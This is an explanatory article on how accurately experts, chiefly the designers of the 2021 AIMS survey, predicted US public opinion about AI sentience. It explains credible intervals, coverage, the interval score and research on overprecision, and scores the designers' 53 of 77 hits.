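# How well experts predict what the public thinks about AI sentience

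## What is being predicted, and by whom

Artificial sentience would be a machine's capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a computer could ever be sentient. The dispute reached a wide audience in 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models had developed subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 at least one leading AI company, Anthropic, had begun to assess the possible welfare of its models.

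A smaller line of research studies whether ordinary people believe machines could feel, and whether they would want such machines protected. Researchers measure these opinions with surveys. A few have also recorded their predictions of the results in advance, which makes it possible to check how well they understood the public. The main case is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, first ran among US adults in late 2021. Its designers predicted ranges for 77 results before collecting any data, and 53 of the results fell within those ranges.

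### Three questions that sound alike

An expert can hold a view on whether AI can be sentient, predict when sentient AI will arrive, or predict how the public will answer a question about it. These are easily confused, partly because researchers often ask the same people about all of them in one sitting. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey that did this with 67 experts in February and March 2025, using "digital minds" to mean computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, which is a view about the nature of minds, and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050, which is a forecast about technology. The experts also estimated how much of the public would believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one's creation. This last estimate is a prediction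 about people's beliefs, and an expert could get it right while being wrong about the other two questions.

An expert's own view on AI sentience can be a poor guide to what the public thinks. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 34.82% of respondents answered yes to "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?", 23.65% answered no, and 41.53% were not sure. An expert who was 90% confident that sentient AI is possible, and therefore expected about 90% of the public to say yes, would have been wrong by about 55 percentage points. A firm sceptic who had read a few opinion polls might have come much closer.

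Dreksler and colleagues also collected second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The median researcher put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, both groups gave a median of 2050. The respondents then guessed the median answers. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the real medians, although each guessed its own group's timeline accurately when the question fixed a probability and asked for a year.

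The AIMS questionnaire can also cause confusion because it asks the public to make forecasts. On average, respondents gave a 60% chance that robots or AIs will be sentient within 100 years. To predict that figure, a forecaster needs to know what people will say, not whether they are right.

Forecasts of survey answers can be checked within months. A forecast of sentient AI by 2050 could take decades to check, and even then people may not agree on whether it came true. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience, the median answer in both groups was only 60%.

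### The AIMS survey

Sentience Institute, the survey's sponsor, would like to see high moral concern for AI, meaning a widespread view that an AI's treatment or welfare matters for its own sake. It launched in 2017 with a focus on farmed animals and reported in 2021 that it had added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020, about a year before the survey. Its research centres on the "moral circle", the boundary around the entities whose interests a society takes into account. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* states the aim of a society in which all sentient beings are inside the inner circle, with legal rights as one important way to get there.

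That interest could have affected the wording of the questions and the staff's expectations. As a precaution, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, predictions and methods, meaning that they lodged them in a public registry before they had the results. They later published the data and code. They also included statements that a campaigner for AI rights would not want people to endorse, such as "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", with which 80% agreed. Preregistration guards well against adjusting a prediction after the fact, but it doesn't prevent leading questions or show how much the wording mattered.

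The polling company Ipsos recruited 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. It used quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The sample still did not fully match the census on some of these, including income and education, so the researchers weighted the answers by raking. Raking adjusts the weights to match the census on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

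Weighting costs some precision, because a few people's answers end up counting for more than others'. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, give a design effect of 1.308. Dividing 1,232 by that figure leaves an effective sample of 942: the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then

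1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 942) ≈ 0.032,

or roughly 3 percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of the draw. People who join online survey panels may differ from other Americans in ways that census weights cannot repair. Still, the figure gives a sense of scale for what follows: a forecast that misses by 2 points may not have missed at all, while sampling luck cannot plausibly account for a miss of 20.

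The questionnaire defined its main terms. It described "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", including robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, with or without a body, existing now or in the future. It defined "sentience" as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The researchers left other terms undefined, including "moral circle" and "welfare", to spare respondents some reading and to avoid imposing their own meanings. They accept that some people may have misunderstood these terms.

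These definitions also limit which results can be compared. In their survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. The median AI researcher gave a 70% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2100. When a subset of 254 researchers considered AI systems able to experience pain and suffering, the median fell to 40%. Caviola and Saad set a higher bar of a different kind by telling their experts to consider only digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

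### How the agreement rate works

Most of the AIMS opinion items were statements with six possible responses: strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree and strongly agree. The scale had no neutral midpoint. Respondents could instead choose "no opinion", which gave a way out to people who thought the whole idea of a sentient machine absurd. The headline figure for each statement is its agreement rate:

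agreement rate = (somewhat agree + agree + strongly agree) ÷ (all respondents − no opinion)

The 2021 AIMS survey asked respondents whether they would back a worldwide ban on developing sentient AI. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 16.86% of the weighted sample had no opinion and that 57.68% of those with an opinion agreed. Out of every 100 people, about 48 supported the ban, 35 opposed it, and 17 had no opinion. The ban therefore had majority support among people with an opinion, but not among everyone surveyed. Similarly, support for granting legal rights to sentient AIs was 37% among those with an opinion and 32% among everyone surveyed.

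Anyone forecasting such a figure has to know which denominator applies and that "somewhat agree" counts as much as "strongly agree". Even at Sentience Institute, two of the four people who made predictions had not counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Pauketat and colleagues therefore left those two people's predictions out of the published comparison but kept them in the preregistration.

For some items, the result to predict was an average or a median. Respondents rated current AIs from 0 to 100 on mind perception, the extent to which people attribute capacities such as feeling or reasoning to an AI, and the result to predict was the average rating. For the number of years until AIs are sentient, it was the median. When the researchers combined related items into indices, they counted "no opinion" as the midpoint of a seven-point scale. These answers therefore pull an index towards the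 middle, but they are excluded from the agreement rate.

### Who makes the forecasts

Janet Pauketat, Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis designed the survey, including its statements, scale and section order, and they knew the earlier research on attitudes to robots and AI. Because they knew the questionnaire best, they were likely to do well on anything that depends on its details. It is less clear whether they can imagine meeting the idea of artificial sentience for the first time, since they spend their working lives on it.

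Forecasters on the website Metaculus, by contrast, have practice in stating how unsure they are and in looking for comparable cases. They had no part in writing the AIMS survey, and most of them presumably had no special knowledge of how Americans think about robots. Users submit probability forecasts on all kinds of questions and can revise them as they learn more, and the site combines the forecasts for each question into one. For two weeks in March 2022, after the AIMS fieldwork had ended but before publication, between 30 and 47 users forecast each of five AIMS results.

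AI researchers know the technology, but that helps them less than it may seem in predicting what the public thinks. Dreksler and colleagues recruited researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation ended up in the sample. The researchers and the public gave similar timelines but differed sharply over what a machine needs in order to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, whereas no majority of researchers thought so for any capability on the list. They also differed on policy, with 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreeing that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience. A researcher who assumed that the public shared the profession's outlook would have been about right on timelines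 but badly wrong on this policy question, with no obvious way to tell beforehand where the assumption would fail.

Digital-minds specialists study the possibility of machine consciousness and its consequences. They have thought longest about the moral questions, and some of them also survey the public. The 67 people in Caviola and Saad's study included 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 people who worked on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that their recruiting probably brought in too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The group's forecasts of public opinion can't be scored yet, and they rest on the large assumption that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040.

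Social scientists who study attitudes ought to know more than any of these groups about how people answer questionnaires, including acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They should also have a sense of how quickly opinion on a new subject tends to change. They have made few predictions about sentient AI, so the evidence on their skill comes mostly from forecasts on other social questions.

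### Why anyone wants such forecasts

A survey measures public opinion more reliably than a forecast does, but a forecast range written down beforehand lets researchers measure how surprising the result is. Without one, almost any result can look obvious once it is known. Pauketat and colleagues, the AIMS researchers, wrote that if they found the public much more opposed to AI rights than they had expected, that might be a reason to put more resources into studying where the opposition came from. They suggested perceived threat and prejudice against minds not made of carbon-based material as possible sources.

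Forecasts are also useful where no survey exists. Caviola and Saad offer theirs as evidence on how much priority companies and governments should give to preparing for digital minds, which depends partly on how the public would react. Pollsters can't ask people about their reaction to something that hasn't happened and be sure the answers will hold. Planners therefore have to rely on someone's sense of the public, and the 2021 AIMS predictions are one of the few cases where that sense was checked against survey results. People showed more moral concern for sentient AI than the researchers had expected, a surprise in the opposite direction from the one in the researchers' example.

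## How to judge a forecast given as a range

Each range the AIMS designers predicted was an 80% credible interval, meaning they believed it had an 80% chance of containing the result. Forecasters usually split the other 20% evenly, leaving a 10% chance that the result falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above.

A pollster calculates a survey's confidence interval after the fieldwork, from the sample size and the answers. If the pollster drew many samples in the same way and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the figure for the whole population. A credible interval looks similar but describes what a particular person believes, so two people who know different things can give different intervals for the same item without either making a mistake. The names are easy to confuse. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence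 in interval estimates*, call forecasters' ranges "subjective confidence intervals" and mention "credible intervals" as one of several other names for them.

A forecast range for a survey result should allow for sampling error, because the forecaster is predicting the figure the pollster will publish, which depends partly on who happens to be sampled. Even a forecaster who knew that exactly 50% of US adults agreed with a statement should give an 80% interval of about 48% to 52% for the 2021 AIMS survey. That survey's margin of error of about 3 points corresponds to a standard error (the typical gap between the sample's figure and the population's) of 1.6 points, and the middle 80% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre.

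For a forecaster with ordinary doubts, sampling error adds very little, because the two uncertainties combine as squares:

total uncertainty = √(forecaster's own uncertainty² + sampling error²)

A forecaster who would allow 8 points either way when predicting the population's opinion needs to allow only 8.3 points when predicting the survey's figure, because sampling error adds little to the range. The forecaster should also allow for an unrepresentative panel or a leading question, which sampling error doesn't cover.

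### Coverage, calibration, sharpness and bias

The simplest check on a set of intervals is their coverage, the share that contained the result. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting disease from wastewater, measures coverage on a given date as the share of locations where the actual value fell inside the forecaster's interval. A forecaster is calibrated if coverage matches the stated probability in the long run, so that 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. One miss isn't evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should miss about one time in five.

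Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, whether or not they contain the result. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. A simple measure of bias is the result minus the interval's midpoint, averaged over all the forecasts. A forecaster can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as in this invented example of two people forecasting five survey items.

| Survey result | Forecaster A's 80% interval | Forecaster B's 80% interval |
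|---|---|---|
| 22% | 15% to 85% | 28% to 34% |
| 35% | 15% to 85% | 25% to 31% |
| 48% | 15% to 85% | 53% to 59% |
| 61% | 15% to 85% | 48% to 54% |
| 90% | 15% to 85% | 87% to 93% |

Forecaster A has noticed that about four in five survey results fall between 15% and 85%, and gives that range every time. A's coverage is exactly 80%, but the forecasts don't show which statements are popular. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, describes the same problem with single probabilities. An assessor who always answers with the overall average can be extremely well calibrated and still convey no information.

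Forecaster B's midpoints are off by −9, +7, −8, +10 and 0 points. These errors sum to zero, so B is unbiased, and none is larger than 10 points. But only one of B's five intervals contains the result. B is overprecise because the intervals are too narrow for the confidence claimed.

### The interval score

Judged by coverage alone, A beats B easily. A forecaster could even reach 80% coverage by answering "0% to 100%" to eight questions out of ten and giving absurd ranges for the other two. The interval score closes this loophole by counting width as well as misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, but it works for any number. For an interval meant to contain the result with probability 1 − α,

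interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the result falls outside

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. It is 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% one. Lower scores are better.

Take an invented case in which 58% of respondents agree with a statement. An 80% interval of 20% to 40% is 20 points wide and misses by 18, so it scores 20 + 10 × 18 = 200. An interval of 10% to 70% contains the result and scores its width, 60. Had the result been 30%, the first interval would have scored 20 and the second still 60. (Some papers reverse the sign so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work has settled on lower.)

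The multiplier of 10 gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe. Raising the top of the interval by one point always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 10 if the result lies above the new top. The change is worth making if the chance of such a high result is more than 10%. The same holds at the bottom, so forecasters expect the lowest score from an interval that leaves a 10% chance at each end, which is the 80% interval they were asked for. Unlike coverage, this score is what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters can expect no better score from any forecast than from the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this property encourages careful and honest assessments.

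On the five invented items above, A's average score is 80 and B's is 50. B did better despite poor coverage because B's intervals were narrow and missed by only a little. Intervals extending 9 points either side of the same midpoints would have contained four of the five results and cut B's average to 20, so most of B's score comes from overprecision.

The penalties for misses can also reveal bias. Bracher and colleagues recommend separating the penalties for results above the interval from those for results below it. They also describe an extension, the weighted interval score, for forecasters who give a median and several intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies the single-interval version to 80% intervals for epidemics.

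Different scores can rank the same forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One centres on 60, and the other, which has a narrower spread, centres on 80. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, ranks the wider forecast higher, while the weighted interval score ranks the closer one higher. They argue that the closer forecast would have been more useful to someone planning hospital beds, though they add that the choice of score could depend on the consequences of each kind of error. There is a similar case for counting distance in survey forecasts, since expecting 40% agreement when the result is 42% misjudges the public much less than expecting 40% when it is 75%.

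### When is low coverage more than bad luck?

Suppose that 70 of a forecaster's 100 intervals contain the result, when the forecaster claimed 80%. If every interval had its own independent 80% chance, the number of hits would follow the binomial distribution:

P(k hits out of n) = [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges has about a 1.1% chance of scoring 70 or fewer hits out of 100, so bad luck would be a poor explanation for that result. The chance of 7 or fewer hits out of 10 is 32%, so a forecaster with 7 hits could well be calibrated, even though the coverage is the same.

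A forecaster's errors on a survey like AIMS are not independent, because the same people answer every item on the same day and the forecaster brings one general picture of the public to all of them. If the public is warmer towards machines than the forecaster thinks, many intervals will miss for that same reason, and those misses are closer to one mistake than to many separate ones.

A standard correction replaces the number of items n with an effective number:

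effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between misses across all pairs of items. It is 0 if a miss on one item doesn't change the chance of a miss on another, and 1 if all the intervals hit or miss together. The formula comes from the variance of coverage. That variance is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n for independent items, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent items would give the same variance.

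Even weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of items. With 100 items and an r of 0.1, the effective number is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. The standard deviation of a calibrated forecaster's coverage rises from 4 percentage points to 13, so coverage of 70% is no longer surprising. Adding items helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or 10 here. With an r of 0.02, the effective number is about 34, and coverage of 70% would be mildly suspicious.

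We can't learn much about r from one survey, since we see only one outcome of whatever the items have in common. In practice, we can try several plausible values and check whether the conclusion still holds. Comparing two forecasters' scores raises a similar problem. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for such comparisons has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on one another.

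A small test can also fail to reveal poor calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a 100-item test, this assessor's chance of appearing perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. They also warn against asking many people only a few questions, because those questions may happen to be misleading. If a thousand people forecast the same five survey results, there are still only five results to check their forecasts against.

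### How often people's intervals contain the answer

Perfect calibration is a harsh standard for forecasters of public opinion, because hardly anyone meets it in other fields. The classic experiment is by Alpert and Raiffa, circulated in 1969. As Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, the participants were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave ranges for uncertain quantities. In one group, 46% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them, and in another, 40% fell outside ranges that should have contained 99.8%. The researchers then gave new groups detailed feedback after ten questions and urged them to spread out their extreme values. In two of these groups, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still far above the intended 2%.

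A few early studies tested something close to survey forecasting. In work reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Selvidge asked students about themselves, including whether they preferred Scotch or bourbon, and had them estimate how many of the 500 students answering had given each reply. Their 80% ranges missed the true number 24% of the time, close to the ideal 20%. This suggests people may be better at judging their uncertainty about a familiar group than about trivia. But Schaefer and Borcherding also had 22 university students estimate proportions drawn from their own group, and on the first day the students' 98% ranges missed 39% of the time. After four sessions with extensive feedback, the ranges still missed 12% of the time, and people who forecast attitudes to sentient AI have had no comparable practice.

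Forecasters' ranges can be too narrow even when they have background data. In a 1973 study by Brown, 31 people forecast 14 quantities with extensive historical figures in front of them, and 42% of the results fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had given the historical minimum and maximum as their range.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that the hit rates were low mainly because people's intervals were too narrow on the whole, given how accurate their information was. The intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If a forecaster's uncertainty is bell-shaped, an 80% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width will contain the result only about 39% of the time. Inconsistency also lowered the hit rates, since people made some intervals too wide and others too narrow.

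Experts' ranges can miss the truth almost as often as novices' do. McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Everyone was asked for 90% intervals and told to expect about four misses in 40. When the answers were percentages, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. When the answers were quantities, experts' intervals contained the truth 43% of the time and novices' 36%.

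The experts did know more than the novices, since the midpoints of their intervals on the percentage questions were closer to the truth. But their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects on their hit rate nearly cancelled. This is Forecaster B's pattern, and such experts could do better on the interval score than novices with the same coverage. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 more students to guess the hit rates on the percentage questions. The students guessed about 75% for the experts, which was too high, and 48% for the novices, which was not far off.

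In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish overprecision from two other kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance and thinking oneself better than others. In their experiment, 82 students took 18 trivia quizzes and spread 100% of probability over the 11 possible scores, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They were paid under a proper scoring rule. Ranges the students gave 90.5% probability contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The ranges contained it 55.1% of the time when students made them before seeing the quiz, and 85.6% of the time when they made them after taking it. The 55.1% figure is the better guide to forecasting answers to a new kind of question.

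Some weather forecasters do much better. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler, their 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature contained the result 73% and 79% of the time. Weather forecasters make similar forecasts constantly and soon find out whether they were right. However, another study in the same review found them poorly calibrated. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports on a comparison of professional economic forecasters' stated uncertainty with their later errors, made by Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The two matched for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but the forecasters were overconfident beyond that. Overconfidence should therefore be a greater concern in forecasts of public opinion a decade ahead than in forecasts of a survey already under way.

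Researchers still disagree about why intervals come out too narrow. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues that people neglect the many ways in which they could be wrong. But *Wide of the Mark* tested beliefs about chance events with known probabilities and found that people's distributions were too wide. This may fit Moore's account, since a game of chance has few hidden ways to be wrong, but it suggests that people have no general tendency to make ranges too narrow.

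How experts are asked for a range also makes a difference. In a dissertation on overprecision, Haran showed people the whole range of possible values, divided into intervals, and asked for the probability of each one. This reduced overprecision and sometimes removed it. Another method is to ask experts for a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then for their confidence that the range contains the answer. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an experiment with this method in which 80% intervals contained the answer 68.1% of the time. The researchers called this a substantial improvement on earlier studies. The AIMS designers had about the same hit rate, 53 of 77.

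Forecasters who know that their ranges tend to be too narrow can try to correct for it. Andrew Gelman's *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes writing down an intuitive range and then widening it by a fixed factor. Gelman suggests about 1.5 for a 50% range, assuming such ranges actually contain the answer a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, 80% intervals that contain 68% of results should be about 1.3 times as wide. This calculation assumes that results fall above and below the interval about equally often. If they keep landing above it, the forecaster needs to move the interval upwards, because widening it equally at both ends would add half of the extra width below, where it isn't needed.

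## The survey designers' predictions against the 2021 results

The designers filed their predictions with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, in October 2021. They began surveying people recruited by Ipsos in November and finished by 31 December. While the survey was running, they submitted an amended plan because they had trouble recruiting people from some demographic groups, and it was approved in January 2022, just after the survey ended. The amendment dealt with sampling, and Pauketat states that the researchers made their predictions before data collection. The timing matters because researchers who have seen early answers could adjust their forecasts to match.

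### What each range had to contain

Four Sentience Institute researchers predicted 77 results, covering nearly the whole questionnaire, including background questions. Their 80% intervals referred to different quantities depending on the type of question.

For an agree-or-disagree statement, the designers predicted a range for the agreement rate, which left out "no opinion" answers, so they had to estimate how people with an opinion would answer. Pauketat and colleagues report that "no opinion" made up an average of 18% of answers to the statements about policies and activism on behalf of sentient AIs, compared with 4% for the statements about animals.

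For questions answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", the researchers predicted the share of all respondents, including the unsure, who would choose "yes". This makes a large difference when many people are unsure. The share who thought sentient AI possible was 34.82%, but it would have been 60% if the researchers had excluded the unsure, as they excluded "no opinion" answers on other questions.

For ratings, the designers predicted the average. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives the averages from 2023, when the survey repeated these questions. They ranged from 2.46 for video game characters to 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains. A single predicted range of 2.4 to 3.5, little more than a quarter of the scale, would have contained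 all 11. Agreement rates vary much more, so a hit on an average may show less forecasting skill than a hit on an agreement rate, although the two count equally.

Respondents answered the mind perception questions on a slider from 0 to 100, and their answers varied widely. The average rating of current AIs for "having feelings" was 33.65, and the standard error implies a standard deviation of around 30 points. Someone who correctly expected many answers near zero could still have guessed too low an average, because a minority of high ratings pulls it up.

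The designers predicted the median answer to the two questions that called for a number of years. The median counted people who thought sentient AI already existed as zero and excluded people who thought it would never exist. It could therefore have been short even if many people thought sentient AI would never exist.

### Whose predictions counted

Two of the four forecasters, whom Pauketat and colleagues call raters, took "agreement" to mean only "agree" and "strongly agree". If 35% of people with an opinion on a statement agree or strongly agree and another 25% somewhat agree, the headline agreement rate is 60%. A rater who used the narrower meaning and predicted 35% would be exactly right, but would appear to have underestimated agreement by 25 points. Scoring such forecasts against the headline figures would therefore have made the designers look less accurate than they were, by making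 them seem to underestimate agreement.

Leaving out these two raters' predictions was therefore reasonable, but it halved the number of forecasters. Pauketat and colleagues give no score for the omitted predictions in their 2022 write-up. Anyone could still score them fairly by using the raw answers in the public dataset to recalculate each agreement rate without "somewhat agree". The misunderstanding affects only the agree-or-disagree statements, since an average or a median means the same thing under either reading. The footnote explaining the omission does not specify whether all four raters count for the items that use averages or medians.

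Pauketat and colleagues also don't explain how they merged the remaining raters' ranges into one range per item. If one rater says 20% to 40% and the other says 30% to 60%, averaging the endpoints gives 25% to 50%, while taking the full span gives 20% to 60%. The full span contains the result whenever either rater's range does, so it is right at least as often as the better rater. Averaging usually improves coverage too, because the raters' errors partly cancel while the merged range is as wide as their ranges are on average. If two calibrated raters had independent, bell-shaped errors of equal spread, the average of their 80% intervals would contain the result about 93% of the time.

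Colleagues who have written a questionnaire together are unlikely to make independent errors, so the gain here was probably much smaller than that. The merged ranges probably still did somewhat better than a typical rater would have alone.

### The score

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2022), the record that accompanies the dataset, reports that 53 of the 77 results (69%) fell inside the designers' predicted intervals. The designers underestimated 18 results and overestimated 6.

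In the July 2024 version of their paper, Anthis and colleagues reported a higher figure, saying that about 80% of intervals held for predictions by four researchers on 82 of the survey's 86 questions. The five additional questions can't explain the difference, because even if the intervals had held for all five, the total would be 58 out of 82, or 71%, and 80% requires about 66. The researchers must have merged or scored the ranges differently, perhaps by including the two raters omitted earlier. The 2022 record is the better basis for calculation because it gives exact counts, including the misses in each direction.

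The July 2024 version and the 2022 summaries together show how some of the individual forecasts fared.

| Survey item | 2021 result | Designers' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to blackmail people by threatening AIs they care about | 87.6% agreed | 53% to 80%: too low |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues today | 30.3% agreed | 7% to 20%: too low |
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain | 81.6% agreed | Range held |
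| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% agreed | Range held |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48.3% agreed | Range held |
| Current AIs have feelings | 33.7 out of 100 | Too low |
| Current AIs experience emotions | 34.3 out of 100 | Too low |
| Current AIs are rational | 51.4 out of 100 | Range held |
| Current AIs think analytically | 62.7 out of 100 | Range held |

The blackmail and welfare statements belong to a group of nine about how people should treat AIs. They were the only two in the group that the designers predicted wrongly, and the only two that did not use the word "sentient". Results for the other seven, including those on torture, physical damage and reprogramming without consent, fell within the designers' predicted ranges.

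All seven results on the plainest moral statements about sentient machines fell within the designers' predicted ranges. Pauketat and colleagues nevertheless wrote that there was more moral consideration of sentient AIs than they had expected, and Anthis and colleagues likewise conclude that the team underestimated moral concern for the treatment of sentient AI. These findings are compatible, since a result can fall inside a range and still lie well above its middle. The team may also have underestimated support for the policy proposals or the ratings of particular kinds of AI.

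The welfare miss was the more serious of the two. The middle of the blackmail range was 66.5%, and the result was 21 points higher. If the designers' uncertainty followed a bell curve, they gave a result at least that high about a 2% chance, and we would expect one or two surprises of that size among 77 forecasts. The middle of the welfare range was 13.5%, and the result was 17 points higher. This error was smaller but much more surprising, because the range was only 13 points wide. The chance of such a result is about 1 in 2,000 on a bell curve. A curve with a longer upper tail suits small percentages better and raises the chance to about 1 in 90, which is still low.

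The interval score is the width of the forecast range plus 10 for each percentage point by which the range missed the result, so lower scores are better. The blackmail forecast scores 103 (27 for its width and 76 for missing by 7.6 points), and the welfare forecast scores 116. Both did worse than a range of 0% to 100%, which would have scored 100 on either item.

In the mind perception group, the results fell within the designers' predicted ranges for rationality and analytical thinking but above them for feelings and emotions. The designers also underestimated how far people would say that the average digital simulation has emotions, which a separate question measured from 0 to 10. Their error seems to concern feeling in particular, because if they had misjudged how people use a 0 to 100 slider, they would probably have missed on all four slider questions.

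The survey designers had a fair idea of how threatened people would feel by robots and AIs. Most respondents with an opinion agreed that robots or AIs may be harmful to future generations (69%), to people in the USA (64%) and to themselves (51%). The designers also judged the public's respect for machine intelligence fairly well, but they underestimated its belief that machines have feelings.

### Could the shortfall be bad luck?

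If the 77 results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would expect 61.6 hits, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The designers got 53, about 2.5 standard deviations fewer. A calibrated forecaster would get 53 or fewer only about 1.4% of the time, so if the results were independent, the designers' intervals were almost certainly too narrow, badly placed or both.

The assumption is poor because a single misjudgement of the public can cause many misses. The table shows how the conclusion weakens as the misses become more closely related. The chances in the last three rows are bell-curve approximations.

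| Average correlation between misses | Equivalent number of independent items | Standard deviation of hits | Chance of 53 hits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 3.5 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 31 | 5.6 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 7.7 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10.3 | 22% |

The layout of the survey suggests that the true correlation between misses was above zero. Besides the 11 ratings of moral concern, respondents answered 11 questions about how connected each kind of AI is to humans, by choosing between pairs of circles. A forecaster who misjudges how people use the circles may well miss on most of those questions. If misses within each of these two sets correlate at 0.5 and all the other items are independent, only 110 of the 2,926 pairs of items are related, yet the average correlation across all pairs is 0.019. That is nearly the value in the second row of the table, and it doesn't count any link between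 other items, such as two statements about cruelty.

The 53 hits therefore can't establish on their own that the designers were overconfident. But they are consistent with experiments on other subjects, which have repeatedly found overprecision, and they give someone who already expected it no reason to change their mind.

The direction of the misses is separate evidence. If misses were independent and equally likely to fall either way, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6 would occur about 2.3% of the time (a two-sided sign test). If the directions of the misses correlate at 0.1, the figure rises to about 20%.

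A calibrated forecaster would expect 7.7 of the 77 results to fall above the intervals and 7.7 below. The designers had 18 above, 53 inside and 6 below, so all the excess misses were above. If their errors followed a single bell curve, measured in units of each interval's width, this split implies that the intervals were about 16% narrower than they should have been and centred too low by about a sixth of their width. Moving every interval up by that sixth would raise the share of results inside only from 69% to about 72%. Widening them all to the proper width without moving them would raise it to about 77%, and the designers would have needed both changes to reach 80%.

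This calculation treats all 77 items alike. If the low guesses were concentrated in a few subjects, such as feelings, raising only those ranges would have improved the predictions more than raising every range slightly.

### How good is 69%?

The designers' 69% is a good result by the usual standard for such intervals. When McKenzie and colleagues asked experts for 90% ranges on percentages in their own field, fewer than half of the ranges contained the true value. Selvidge's students did better than the designers, at 76%, but they were estimating fellow students' answers to questions about everyday preferences. Neither comparison is exact, because the questions differed in difficulty and the designers' ranges combined estimates from more than one person.

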